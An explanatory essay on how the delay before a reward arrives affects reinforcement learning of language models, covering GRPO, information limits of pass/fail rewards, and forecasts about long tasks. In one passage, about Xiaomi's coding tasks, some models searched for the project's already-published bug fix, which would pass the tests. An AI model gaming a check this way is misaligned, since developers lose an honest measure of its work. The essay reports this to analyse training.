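# How Reward Delay Shapes What Reinforcement Learning Teaches Language Models

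## Reward delay and how language models learn from rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its attempts at a task and making it more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Developers of large language models rely heavily on this method, which needs a steady supply of scores. Tasks differ greatly in how soon they can be scored. A program can check the answer to a maths problem against the known answer in a fraction of a second. A change to a piece of software can pass its tests within minutes, but whether it was a good change also depends on how well other programmers can work with it over the next year of maintenance. A research group that picks one direction over another may wait several years to find out whether it chose well, and may never know for certain, since nobody sees what the rejected direction would have produced.

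The maths problem is by far the cheapest of these to train on. If developers favour tasks like it, models could become excellent at short, checkable work and stay weaker at decisions whose consequences arrive late. Researchers disagree about whether this happens, partly because they disagree about what training does with a reward.

### From predicting text to earning rewards

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, developers run the model over a huge amount of text and adjust its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a detailed public account of six models from a team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, reports 15.1 trillion tokens for the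 largest. Feedback in pretraining is immediate because the text supplies the correct next token at every position. The text also includes many accounts of decisions and their outcomes, so a model can learn something about delayed consequences before it receives any reward.

In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model writes the text itself. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) defines the usual terms as they apply to language models. The *policy* is the model, seen as a rule that gives a probability to each possible next action. An *action* is a token, and the model chooses it based on the *state*, which is the prompt plus everything written so far. A *run*, also called a trajectory, rollout or episode, is one complete attempt at a task, from the first token to the final result. A *reward* is a number that scores what happened,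 and the *return* is the sum of the rewards over a run.

In much of reinforcement learning, the return gives less weight to later rewards. *Expert Knowledge-driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing* (2026) uses the standard form, in which a reward $t$ steps in the future is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the *discount factor* $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its value, and a reward 1,000 steps away keeps less than 0.01%. Because $t$ counts steps rather than elapsed time, the discount is the same whether two actions are a second or a year apart.

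Pan and colleagues define the objective for language models without a discount factor, as the sum of the rewards until the response ends. Very often the only reward is an *outcome reward*, which scores the final result of the run, so the return equals that score whether the run took fifty tokens or a hundred thousand. Developers can also score intermediate steps with *process rewards*. If training with this objective makes models short-sighted, discounting is not the reason.

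The training program turns rewards into changes in the model through what researchers call a policy-gradient update. The model first produces a number of runs. For each run, the program works out how to shift the parameters so as to make that run more probable, and then shifts them by an amount that depends on how well the run did. A run that did badly gets a shift the other way. In symbols, the average direction of change is

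$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,A(x,y)\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\right]$$

where $x$ is the task, $y$ is the run, $\theta$ stands for the parameters, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model produces that run on that task. $A$ is the *advantage*: how much better the run did than some baseline. In the simplest version, which Su, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, write out, the raw reward stands in the place of $A$. If rewards are 1 for success and 0 for failure, that version strengthens successes and ignores failures. Subtracting a baseline lets failures count too.

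### Verifiable rewards and the GRPO rule

Earlier post-training of chat models took its rewards mostly from a second model that predicted which answer people would prefer. A *verifiable reward* comes instead from an automatic check, such as a unit test or a comparison with a known answer. Kyars, in the online reference book *What is RLVR?*, also includes formal validation, such as a proof checker accepting a proof. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that it uses verifiable rewards because every prompt in its training set has an unambiguous programmatic check, which removes the need for a separate reward model whose errors might overwhelm the signal.

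How verifiable a task is depends partly on the checker. Su and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on free-form exam questions with reference answers, in subjects such as law, medicine and economics. The model answered 15.0% of the test questions correctly before training, 22.6% after training with a rule that checked for an exact match, and 30.3% after training with a small language model that estimated the probability of a match. Exact matching presumably rejected correct answers that were worded unexpectedly. Both checkers relied on reference answers, though, which don't exist for plenty of valuable work.

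The most common way of turning verifiable rewards into advantages is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) calls the workhorse of the field. An older method, PPO, trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect and uses the prediction as its baseline. GRPO does without that network, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) describes. It has the model attempt the same task several times and measures each run against the others in the group:

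$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of run $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group.

Suppose a model tries a problem 8 times. Two runs reach the right answer and earn a reward of 1, and the other 6 earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25. The standard deviation, taken over the whole group as in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.433. Each success therefore gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58. The advantage of each success is three times as large in magnitude as that of each failure, and the advantages across the group add up to zero. A success gets a larger advantage when successes are rarer. If only 1 of the 8 runs had succeeded, its advantage would have been about +2.65.

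If all 8 runs succeed, or all 8 fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on two models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a filter that drops such groups. Developers also choose tasks to avoid them. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on another large Chinese model, describes keeping maths and science problems that the previous model solved rarely or never but that stronger models could solve. Details of the rule vary. GLM-5 used groups of 32 in its reasoning stage, and Xiaomi used groups of 16. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the developer DeepSeek subtracts the mean but skips the division, which would give +0.75 and −0.25 in the worked example.

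Basic GRPO applies a run's advantage to every token in the run. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) points out that this does not show which decision mattered.

The rule also means that no run in a group can get its advantage until all of them have a score. This wait is trivial for a maths problem, but for the software change that has to survive a year of maintenance, the group would sit unused for a year. The whole reinforcement-learning stage of the largest model in *K2-Horizon* took 4.7 days. A reward that takes a year would take more than seventy times as long as that stage, and the developer would probably have moved on to another model before it arrived.

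### Four meanings of "long horizon"

Papers describe tasks as "long-horizon" for several reasons. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of more than 1,500 papers, criticizes the field for mixing up the number of steps a task needs, the amount of text a model can take in at once, and a system's ability to keep information between sessions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) lists other measures, including tool calls, clock time and changes to outside systems.

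One of their cases shows that an agent can take many steps and accomplish little. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. The run contained 98 actions and lasted 22 minutes, but only two actions changed anything outside the agent, and both were mistakes. Repeated errors can also lengthen a run, so that a job that needs twenty operations can take eighty.

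For the question of delayed rewards, four quantities matter, and they can vary separately.

*Step delay* is the number of tokens or actions between a decision and the reward that reflects it. Runs in the training of *MiMo-V2.6* averaged roughly 110,000 to 150,000 tokens. If the model settles on a plan in the first thousand tokens of such a run, the step delay for that decision is about a hundred thousand tokens, even if the tests return a score within seconds of the run's end.

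The *computing cost* of a run is what the developer pays to produce it and train the model on it. Each training step at Xiaomi used 1,568 prompts with 16 runs each, for a total of about 25,000 runs and three billion tokens. Reinforcement learning for the larger model cost 2.6 million dollars, of which 43.8% went to producing runs, 43.5% to updating the model and 12.7% to grading. Long runs are therefore expensive even when the reward is instant. Waiting for a reward takes hardly any computation, so a model can write a one-line prediction about next year for a fraction of a cent.

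*Resolution delay* is the calendar time between a decision and the evidence of whether it was right. That one-line prediction has almost no step delay and a resolution delay of a year. A simulation can have a long step delay and a short resolution delay. Wang and colleagues note that Vending-Bench, a test in which a model manages a simulated vending-machine business, has runs of more than 20 million tokens. The simulated months pass as fast as the computer can run them, so the reward arrives quickly. What a model learns from that reward depends on how closely the simulated customers and suppliers resemble real ones.

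The remaining quantity is *how easily the result can be checked*. A result that is available quickly can still be hard to check. Anyone can look at a web page as soon as a model finishes it, but no rule determines whether the page looks good. Research is even harder to check. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that try to do science, describes rewards that are harder to verify than the task itself. A training system may perfectly record everything an agent did and still reward it for confidently retrieving an outdated fact.

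Even software tests can miss behaviour that the task required or reject a valid solution. Xiaomi therefore had a coding agent attempt each task four times and a second agent audit whether the rewards matched the quality of the work. When asked to repair a bug, some of Xiaomi's models searched for the fix that the project's programmers had already published. Copying such a fix would pass the tests, so the reward would reinforce copying.

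The table places six tasks by how soon their results arrive and how far a program can check them.

| | A program can check the result | Checking takes judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Fast (seconds to hours) | A contest maths problem; a bug fix that must pass existing tests | The look of a web page |
| Slow (months to years) | A forecast of next year's inflation rate; a software change that must go a year without anyone undoing it | A choice of research direction |

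The software change is a borderline case. A program can detect that somebody reversed it, but can't easily detect that it made every later improvement take twice as long, which is often what maintainers mind most.

### Execution and judgement

The claim that a model can handle long tasks can refer to two different abilities. *Long-task execution* means carrying a well-specified task through many steps to a result that can be checked at the end. *Long-horizon judgement* means choosing well when the consequences arrive late or cannot be checked soon. Suppose a company is considering moving its payment records to a new kind of database. Converting every table, keeping the old and new systems in agreement and making all the tests pass is execution, and it may take weeks of skilled work. Deciding whether to move at all might take only a paragraph to write down, but it calls for judgement because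 the company will depend on the new database for a decade.

Most measurements concern execution, largely because of how tasks are defined. Chen and colleagues define a task as a desired end state with a checkable criterion for having reached it, such as "resolve this GitHub issue". Choosing a research direction has no such criterion, so it hardly counts as a task under this definition. The best-known measure of progress on long tasks is the *time horizon* of the evaluation organisation METR, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that a model completes half the time. A longer time horizon is good evidence of better execution. How much it reflects judgement is less clear, but it probably reflects some, because an eight-hour task contains many choices about what to try first whose results show up only hours later in the same run.

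Training that favors quick, checkable rewards may improve long-task execution while long-horizon judgement falls behind, or what a model learns from quick rewards may carry over to slow decisions as well. Either step delay or resolution delay could be a serious obstacle without the other being one, so evidence about one does not show whether the other is a problem.

### What published recipes train on

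Published training recipes draw rewards from fairly similar sources, though the leading closed laboratories reveal much less about their methods. Su and colleagues observe that the successes up to 2025 came mainly in maths and code. The recipes of 2026 add work with tools. *GLM-5* lists maths, science, code and problems that call for tools, then more than 10,000 environments built on real software-engineering problems, along with command-line tasks and difficult searches. Its last stage of reinforcement learning covers writing, translation and role-play, scored by a combination of fixed rules and reward models. The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) lists code, search, and tool use across more than 150 simulated services. For its largest model, the K2 Team trained separate experts in search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and following instructions. Xiaomi's training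 tasks cover code, office workflows, visual design and the reproduction of known security bugs.

Several of these recipes explicitly aim to make checking inexpensive. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes environments in which the developer can collect and evaluate runs at low cost, and it credits "essentially all of the observed gains" to the scale, diversity and verifiability of the tasks and environments. That is a strong statement from people who saw the training first-hand, but it doesn't separate the effect of verifiability from that of scale and diversity. Xiaomi's office tasks use imitation software that runs locally and returns to a fixed starting state for every run. The reset makes training reproducible, but it also removes any consequences the agent's decisions would have had the following month.

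Training also includes some work that is harder to check. For open-ended web design, Xiaomi's grader applies a list of criteria to each page, then compares the pages in a group and gives higher rewards to the clearly better ones. Developers also make tasks longer on purpose. Xiaomi had agents widen the scope of programming tasks, add dependencies between components and write tests for the resulting chain of steps. Such changes increase step delay and the amount of computing needed, but they don't affect resolution delay, since the tests can run as soon as the model stops working.

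## The view that slow rewards push training towards short tasks

Longer tasks require more computing for each reward. Some people expect this to leave models weak at decisions whose results take a long time to appear. They argue that a long run gives a model little more to learn from than a short one, so training yields less for the same amount of computing as tasks grow. In their view, developers therefore fill training with tasks that resolve quickly, and models improve most at the kind of work they practise. The claim about computing has the strongest support, most of which is arithmetic.

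### How much a pass or a fail can teach

Information theory measures how much someone learns from an event by how surprising the event is. An event with probability $p$ carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so a fair coin landing heads carries 1 bit and an event with a 1 in 1,024 chance carries 10 bits.

Suppose a model passes a task with probability $p$, and the reward shows only whether it passed. A pass carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits and happens a fraction $p$ of the time. A fail carries $\log_2(1/(1-p))$ bits and happens the rest of the time. The average reward therefore carries

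$$H(p) = p\,\log_2\frac{1}{p} + (1-p)\,\log_2\frac{1}{1-p}$$

The slope of this curve is $\log_2((1-p)/p)$, which is positive when $p$ is below one half and negative when it is above, so $H$ peaks at exactly 1 bit when the success rate is 50%. A pass/fail reward therefore can't carry more than 1 bit on average, however long the run. At a success rate of 10%, each pass carries 3.32 bits and each fail 0.15, but passes are rare, so the average is 0.47 bits. At 1% or 99%, the average is 0.08 bits.

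### Ord's comparison with pretraining

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, used this limit to compare reinforcement learning with pretraining in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). His unit is the computing needed to produce one token and learn from it.

In pretraining, a model uses that computing to learn the identity of the next token. GPT-3 had about 50,000 tokens to choose from and GPT-4 about 100,000. At the very start, when a model doesn't know which tokens are common, it can learn at most about 16 bits from each one. Once it knows how often each token occurs, the figure falls to about 11. Ord puts it at about 3 for most of pretraining, because the preceding text makes the next token fairly predictable. As a check, he assumes that GPT-4 has about $10^{12}$ parameters, which can hold about $3 \times 10^{13}$ bits, and that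 it trained on about $10^{13}$ tokens. That leaves room for about 3 bits per token.

For reasoning runs, Ord looks at DeepSeek-R1, which used about 12,000 tokens on each problem from the AIME, an American maths contest. A later version used about 23,000. A single pass/fail reward at the end of such a run provides less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. For long agent tasks, he starts from METR's tests, which allowed OpenAI's o3 about 16 million tokens per task, including everything the model read. He guesses that about a million of those were output, so training on such tasks would provide less than 1 bit per million tokens.

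Pretraining's 3 bits per token is at least 30,000 times the figure for the reasoning runs and 3 million times the figure for the agent tasks. Xiaomi's 2026 training runs fall in between.

*sft v rl* (2025) repeats an estimate by John Schulman, of the company Thinking Machines, for how much information the rewards provide in reinforcement learning on MATH, a set of maths problems. With 10,000 problems and 32 runs on each, the rewards come to at most 320,000 bits. At 3 bits per token, a model in pretraining could get as much from about 107,000 tokens of text, roughly the length of a novel.

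### Why low success rates make it worse

Ord's figures allow for the best case, in which the model succeeds half the time. Dwarkesh Patel, who writes and hosts a podcast about AI, argues that for most of training the success rate is far from that. He splits the learning per unit of computing into two factors:

$$\frac{\text{bits}}{\text{FLOP}} = \frac{\text{samples}}{\text{FLOP}} \times \frac{\text{bits}}{\text{sample}}$$

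A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and a sample is one token of training text or one run. Longer runs yield fewer samples per FLOP, and the success rate determines how much information each sample provides.

Patel gives the example of an untrained model completing "The sky is" from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. In pretraining, the model receives the answer, "blue", which carries 16.6 bits of information. In reinforcement learning, it guesses "halcyon", receives only the signal that this is wrong, and guesses again. Because each guess has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being right, the reward carries only about 0.0002 bits on average.

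The two methods provide equal information at a success rate of 50%, and above that the reward provides more than the correct answer would. Patel thinks this helps little. Going from one success in 100,000 to one in 10,000 takes about as much computing as the next tenfold improvement, so a model would spend most of its training where rewards provide almost no information. The updates would also be erratic, because most batches would contain no successes and a rare success would cause a large jump.

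In practice, developers begin with a pretrained model and choose tasks that it sometimes solves, so they avoid the worst of this problem. Longer tasks can bring it back. Suppose, for illustration, that a task has 100 steps, that the model gets each one right 95% of the time, and that it can't repair a mistake. It will then succeed in 0.6% of runs, and each reward will carry about 0.05 bits of information on average. Under these assumptions, making a task longer reduces both of Patel's factors. Real agents notice and fix some of their mistakes, so the effect is usually smaller.

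Ord notes that if developers train on easy tasks instead, a model that already passes nearly every time learns little from each reward. This is a problem for developers who want to raise reliability above 99%, which many practical uses require.

### The cost of waiting

These calculations cover only computing, but waiting for results also slows training. Suppose a developer keeps 10,000 environments running in parallel and starts a new task in each as soon as the result of the previous one is known. The last column of the table uses 25,000 results because that is about the number of runs in one of Xiaomi's training steps.

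| Time until each task resolves | Results per day | Time to collect 25,000 results at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 14.4 million | 2.5 minutes |
| 1 day | 10,000 | 2.5 days |
| 90 days | about 111 | about 225 days |

More environments would raise the rate. A million would return about 11,000 of the 90-day results per day, but the first result would still not arrive until day 90.

Slow rewards discourage training on slow projects more than on slow predictions, because more has to keep running until the reward arrives. An agent halfway through a software project needs a live copy of the project, while a forecast can be stored as a line in a database until the outcome is known.

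Even waits of only minutes can waste a lot of hardware time. *Heddle* (2026) found that the slowest agent runs took more than four times as long as the median run. If a system waits for every run before it updates the model, much of the hardware sits idle until the last one finishes. *RollArt* (2025) describes tests in which the average time rose to 513 seconds when environments timed out, with environment resets taking 78% of that time.

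Newer systems update the model from finished groups while other runs continue. This offsets some of the delay, but *Sandman* (2026), a paper on a service that supplies training environments, points out that a waiting run still occupies a slot. Slow environments can therefore mean fewer runs finish each day. A time limit caps the wait, but it also ends the run and excludes any later result.

*QwenGyre* (2026) describes a system for training agents on tasks with hundreds of dependent interactions. Developers are training on longer runs despite the expense, but the expense gives them a reason to prefer tasks whose results are available as soon as the run ends.

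### What developers choose to train on

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei links quick checking to successful training. According to his law, the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. His conditions for a verifiable task include that everyone agrees on what a good solution is, that checking one takes a few seconds, and that many checks can run at once. Fast checks let a developer make many updates to the model, each with plenty of signal. Wei's example of a very slow check is testing a diet of only bison and broccoli. Anyone can propose the diet in a sentence, but it would take years to find out whether it is good for people. He expects AI to develop a "jagged edge", with much greater ability on verifiable tasks.

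Wei supports the law by pointing out that most benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has solved most of them. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because past benchmarks included few slow tasks that AI could have failed. Wei notes that a benchmark without the properties that make checking easy would struggle to become popular.

The training recipes of 2026 emphasise code, maths, search and simulated services, as one would expect from Wei's law. But this doesn't show that delay is the reason, because companies pay well for help with programming, and a developer might favour code even if every test took a week.

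Developers could also train on the quick parts of a slow task and hope that the model learns to combine them. In *What comes next with reinforcement learning* (2025), Nathan Lambert suspected that they were doing this. At the time, training on maths and code took 10,000 to 100,000 tokens per answer, and Lambert estimated that the long tasks people hoped to train on next would take 1 million to 100 million.

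Lambert's evidence was OpenAI's description of Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports. OpenAI said it trained the agent on tasks that required a browser and Python. Lambert inferred that training made the model more reliable at the parts of a long job, and that prompting and longer running times enabled it to complete the whole job. One paragraph of a launch post is weak evidence for that inference. Developers' practices have also changed since then, and the average run at Xiaomi is now longer than the top of Lambert's range for 2025.

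In *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* (2025), Steve Newman estimates that a model gets roughly one bit of learning from each task it attempts. That is tolerable when tasks take seconds or minutes, but for month-long projects, he writes, "One bit of learning per month is a slow way to make progress."

Splitting the project into parts would bring more frequent rewards, but Newman doubts that large projects divide so neatly. While writing one part of a program, he may learn something about the rest of the code, find an easy way to test it, or pick up a small hint that, with twenty others, eventually makes him rethink the whole approach. None of this can happen if a separate agent handles each part and then loses its memory. Longer projects also allow choices that short ones don't, such as spending the first two weeks of a two-month project on prototypes. A model trained only on the parts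 would get no practice in making those choices, even if it became excellent at carrying them out.

Newman's month is best read as a month of human work. A model might do the same work in a few hours, and a developer can run thousands of copies of the project at once. The rate would literally be one bit per month only for a single project that has to wait for something outside the computer, such as customers deciding whether to renew their contracts.

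### Whether models improve mainly where they train

The choice of training tasks matters more when skills carry over poorly from one kind of task to another, and Ord suspects that they carry over less well as reinforcement learning takes a larger share of training. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that developers never had in mind, so better results on one test usually came with better results elsewhere. Users of GPT-3 and GPT-4 kept finding abilities that surprised even the developers. Ord hypothesizes that the scarce information in reinforcement learning can still produce deep skill at the trained tasks, but less breadth.

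His precedents are DeepMind's game-playing systems. Training on one Atari game usually made it harder for the system to learn another, and an agent that was superhuman at Go couldn't play tic-tac-toe. These systems had no general knowledge from pretraining on text, so they are an imperfect guide to language models.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argues from what developers spend money on. He describes a supply chain of companies that build environments to teach models particular skills, such as navigating a web browser or building financial models in Excel. People don't need to rehearse every program they might use, so if models were about to learn on the job as people do, Patel reasons, there would be no point in teaching them these skills in advance. He argues that human-level AI is not close if models aren't about to learn this way. He concludes that for anyone who believes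 a human-like learner is near, training on verifiable outcomes is "doomed".

Patel's example is a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or just looks like one. An AI researcher at the same dinner replied that training a model for this would be easy. Patel answers that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that a job contains hundreds of such small judgements, which change from day to day. Building a separate training process for each would cost more than it saved.

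Patel considers the objection that teaching a skill once, during training, is more efficient than teaching it again for every user. He accepts this for browsers and other common tools but not for skills specific to one company. His argument still has a gap. A developer facing close competition would pay for Excel training that made its model slightly better at Excel, even if earlier training had already taught the model most of the skill. The spending shows that practice on the task itself helps, which is compatible with practice on other tasks helping too.

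Patel also observes that models that excel in programming contests leave foreseeable bugs in real software and take shortcuts that make later changes harder. He suspects that a model gets the same outcome reward whether it thinks a problem through or matches it to a familiar trick. The model comes across tricks far more often than it thinks problems through, so training reinforces the tricks. Longer tasks would correct this only if the tricks stopped working on them, and Patel is unsure whether they would.

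### An older version of the argument

Forecasters worried about slow feedback before developers trained language models in this way. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computing it would take to train an AI system capable of transforming the economy. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used the formula

$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

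$F$ is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second, meaning a second of thought at human speed. $H$ is the *effective horizon length*, which is roughly how many subjective seconds of experience it takes to tell which of two similar models is doing better. The last term is the number of these horizons that a model with $P$ parameters needs to learn from.

Cotra considered any value of $H$ from one second to several years plausible and called it her biggest source of uncertainty. Her median estimates ranged from about $10^{31}$ to about $10^{38}$ FLOP, depending on $H$. To show how much $H$ matters, she estimated the cost of training a small model to pick up unfamiliar video games as fast as a person does. She got about $200 million with a horizon of one hour, while the same formula gives about $56,000 with a horizon of one second.

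A subjective year can take less than a calendar year if the model runs faster than a person. Cotra expected that a model learning over such long horizons would have to run much faster, or training would take too long. Her horizon is therefore closer to step delay than to resolution delay, because running a model faster doesn't make a drug trial finish sooner.

She also gave reasons why the effective horizon might be much shorter than the longest delay in a task. Suppose an agent with a complicated body earns a reward only by walking left for 10,000 steps. Learning to walk is hard, but feedback on it comes quickly. The agent must also learn to keep left, which is very simple but has a horizon of 10,000 steps. If walking has a horizon of one step and makes up 999/1,000 of what the agent has to learn, the average horizon is $(999 \times 1 + 1 \times 10{,}000)/1{,}000$, or about 11 steps.

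Cotra's real example is OpenAI's system for the strategy game Dota 2. By her account, a game lasts about 20 minutes, but the system learned with a horizon of about 2 minutes. As the view predicts, it was excellent at fast combat but mediocre at whole-game strategy, though it still beat human players.

*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a later review by a researcher at the forecasting group Epoch, tentatively concludes that the idea cannot be used in practice to predict training costs. Horizon length is hard to measure, and developers can do most of the training on quick tasks and only a little on slow ones. Someone who spends years learning to run a company also probably gets much of the relevant feedback well before those years are over. The review does find some theoretical support for the basic worry. A longer horizon makes the estimate of how to change the model noisier, so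 training needs more samples to average out the noise.

Cotra's forecast is a poor test of the idea. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later analysis found that she had underestimated how fast effective computing would grow, which is a separate input to the forecast.

### Limits of counting bits

Ord warns that his calculation gives only an upper limit on what a model could learn, and that the model may learn much less. In principle, a model could miss most of the 3 bits per token available in pretraining but learn nearly all of the single bit available in reinforcement learning. Ord doubts that this would make the two equally efficient, because the model would have to learn less than one bit per million tokens in pretraining before reinforcement learning on long agent tasks matched that rate.

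Bits also differ in value. The exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board takes many bits to specify, and almost nobody needs to know it, whereas knowing whether an attempt at a task succeeded is nearly always useful for that task. Patel adds that text on the internet may contain instructions for a job without showing how someone doing it notices and corrects mistakes, which a model can practise in reinforcement learning. This difference in value seems to be the most serious weakness in the comparison, because a millionfold gap in bits could be a far smaller gap in useful learning, and nobody has a way to convert bits into useful learning.

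The limit of 1 bit also applies only to pass/fail rewards. A 32-bit reward could in theory carry 32 bits, though Ord doubts that a model could use more than a few of them. A small experiment suggests that partial scores help. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* compared three rewards for training a model with 0.8 billion parameters to answer questions by searching. One reward gave credit only for matching the correct answer exactly, and the other two gave partial credit for overlapping words. Models trained with the exact-match reward scored worst in all three repetitions, even when they were tested on exact matches.

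The paper suggests that partial credit helps by creating more variation within each group of runs, which gives GRPO more to learn from, but the experiment doesn't establish that this is the cause. The differences between rewards were also fairly small. Training raised the average share of exact answers from 9% to between 27% and 31%, so even the least informative reward roughly tripled it. Partial scores also wouldn't make a slow result arrive any sooner.

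### The slowdown that did not come

Patel's *Blog prize for the big questions about AI* (2026) invited short essays on several questions, including why this reasoning had failed as a forecast. Some people had expected progress to slow as developers relied more on reinforcement learning, because models would have to do days of work before anyone could tell whether they had done it right. A second reason was that developers had multiplied the computing they spent on reinforcement learning many times over between GPT-4 and o3, and couldn't do so again right away. Patel had taken this second reason seriously himself. His December essay cited Ord's estimate that a gain comparable to a new GPT generation would take about a millionfold increase in computing for reinforcement learning.

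Progress stayed fast, and Patel thought it might be speeding up. METR's time horizons kept lengthening. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project moved their forecasts earlier, and within three months one of them changed his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In July 2026, the AI researcher Beren Millidge was still puzzled by the success of reinforcement learning. His *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) calls the intuition that it should be inefficient "extremely obvious".

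The failed forecast is strong evidence against the idea that long runs carry too little information for models to learn much from them. It is weaker evidence against the claim that models improve most on the kinds of tasks they train on, because most measures of progress use tasks with checkable results, where rapid gains would be expected if the claim were true. Bits may have been a poor guide to the pace of progress, and models may still be falling behind on slow decisions. Whether they are depends largely on whether practice on short tasks also builds the skills needed for long ones, and several answers to Patel's question start with that issue.

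## The view that training on short tasks can teach long ones

Some people think that a model can learn to work through long tasks without ever earning a reward at the end of one. A long task consists mostly of short steps, and quick rewards can make each step more reliable. These small gains compound over the task. They also argue that quick rewards teach a model to tell whether unfinished work is going well, which would help it when the final result is still far away.

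### How small gains compound

Suppose a model gets each step of a task right with probability $p$, the steps are independent, and any mistake ruins the task. The chance of getting $n$ steps right in a row is $p^n$. To find the length at which the model succeeds half the time, set $p^n = 0.5$ and take logarithms:

$$n_{50} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p} \approx \frac{0.693}{1-p}$$

The approximation holds when $p$ is close to 1. It shows that halving the error rate doubles the length.

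| Reliability of each step | Length completed half the time | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | about 14 steps | 0.6% |
| 99% | about 69 steps | 37% |
| 99.9% | about 693 steps | 90% |
| 99.99% | about 6,931 steps | 99% |

If practice on single steps raises their reliability from 95% to 99%, the average information in the reward for a 100-step task rises from about 0.05 bits to about 0.95, close to the maximum. Training on short tasks can therefore make longer ones worth training on.

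*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to a short test's score but makes the achievable length ten times greater. Doubling that length from 64 steps to 128 requires raising accuracy from 98.9% to 99.5%, and the next doubling requires only half as large a gain. Task length can therefore grow at a steady exponential rate, as METR had measured, even while the gains on each step shrink.

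### Testing execution alone

Sinha and colleagues then tested how long models last when they have nothing to plan. They gave each model a dictionary that paired 100 common five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

Almost all the models got the first step right nearly every time. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best of the main group, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. A model with a constant 99% reliability would have taken about 69 turns to fall that far. The models were nearly perfect at looking up numbers or adding pairs of them separately, so the difficulty was in keeping track of the total while doing both. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, even though most of the smaller ones could already do each step.

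Accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers in the conversation record, varying how many were wrong. When the record was entirely correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more errors it contained, the less accurate they were. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. Their explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to continue the text in front of it, so a record full of mistakes makes further mistakes more likely. Making the model larger did not remove the effect.

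Qwen3 models that reason before they answer did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have shifted these models towards getting the task right and away from continuing the text, which would be good evidence that quick rewards help with long tasks. But the software also removes their earlier reasoning between turns, so they may approach each turn afresh. The experiment does not separate the two explanations. Removing old turns also helped models that answer directly, but asking models to recheck their totals gave mixed results.

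Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in one answer. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, could do at most a few additions, while its reasoning version, R1, could do over 100. Among the leading models of September 2025, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, and the next best, Claude 4 Sonnet, could add 432.

Keeping a running total is far simpler than most work, and Sinha and colleagues say that doing it well is necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks. They also read annotated failures from three more realistic agent tests and judged that between 20% and 48% of them resembled self-conditioning. The estimate is rough because it is often debatable whether a particular step was wrong.

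### A million steps without an error

One way to keep a model from being misled by its own mistakes is to hide them. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this with the Towers of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves. The researchers used a new call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for each move and gave it only the general strategy, the current position and the previous move.

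For each move, the system kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability $p$ and competes with a single wrong one, the chance that it wins by being the first to lead by $k$ votes is

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

At 99% reliability, a lead of three votes reduces the error rate to about one in a million, and a lead of four to about one in 100 million. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks remain feasible. The formula assumes that errors are independent. Meyerson and colleagues found that errors in overlong and badly formatted answers tended to be correlated, so the system discarded those answers. The system completed all the moves without a mistake.

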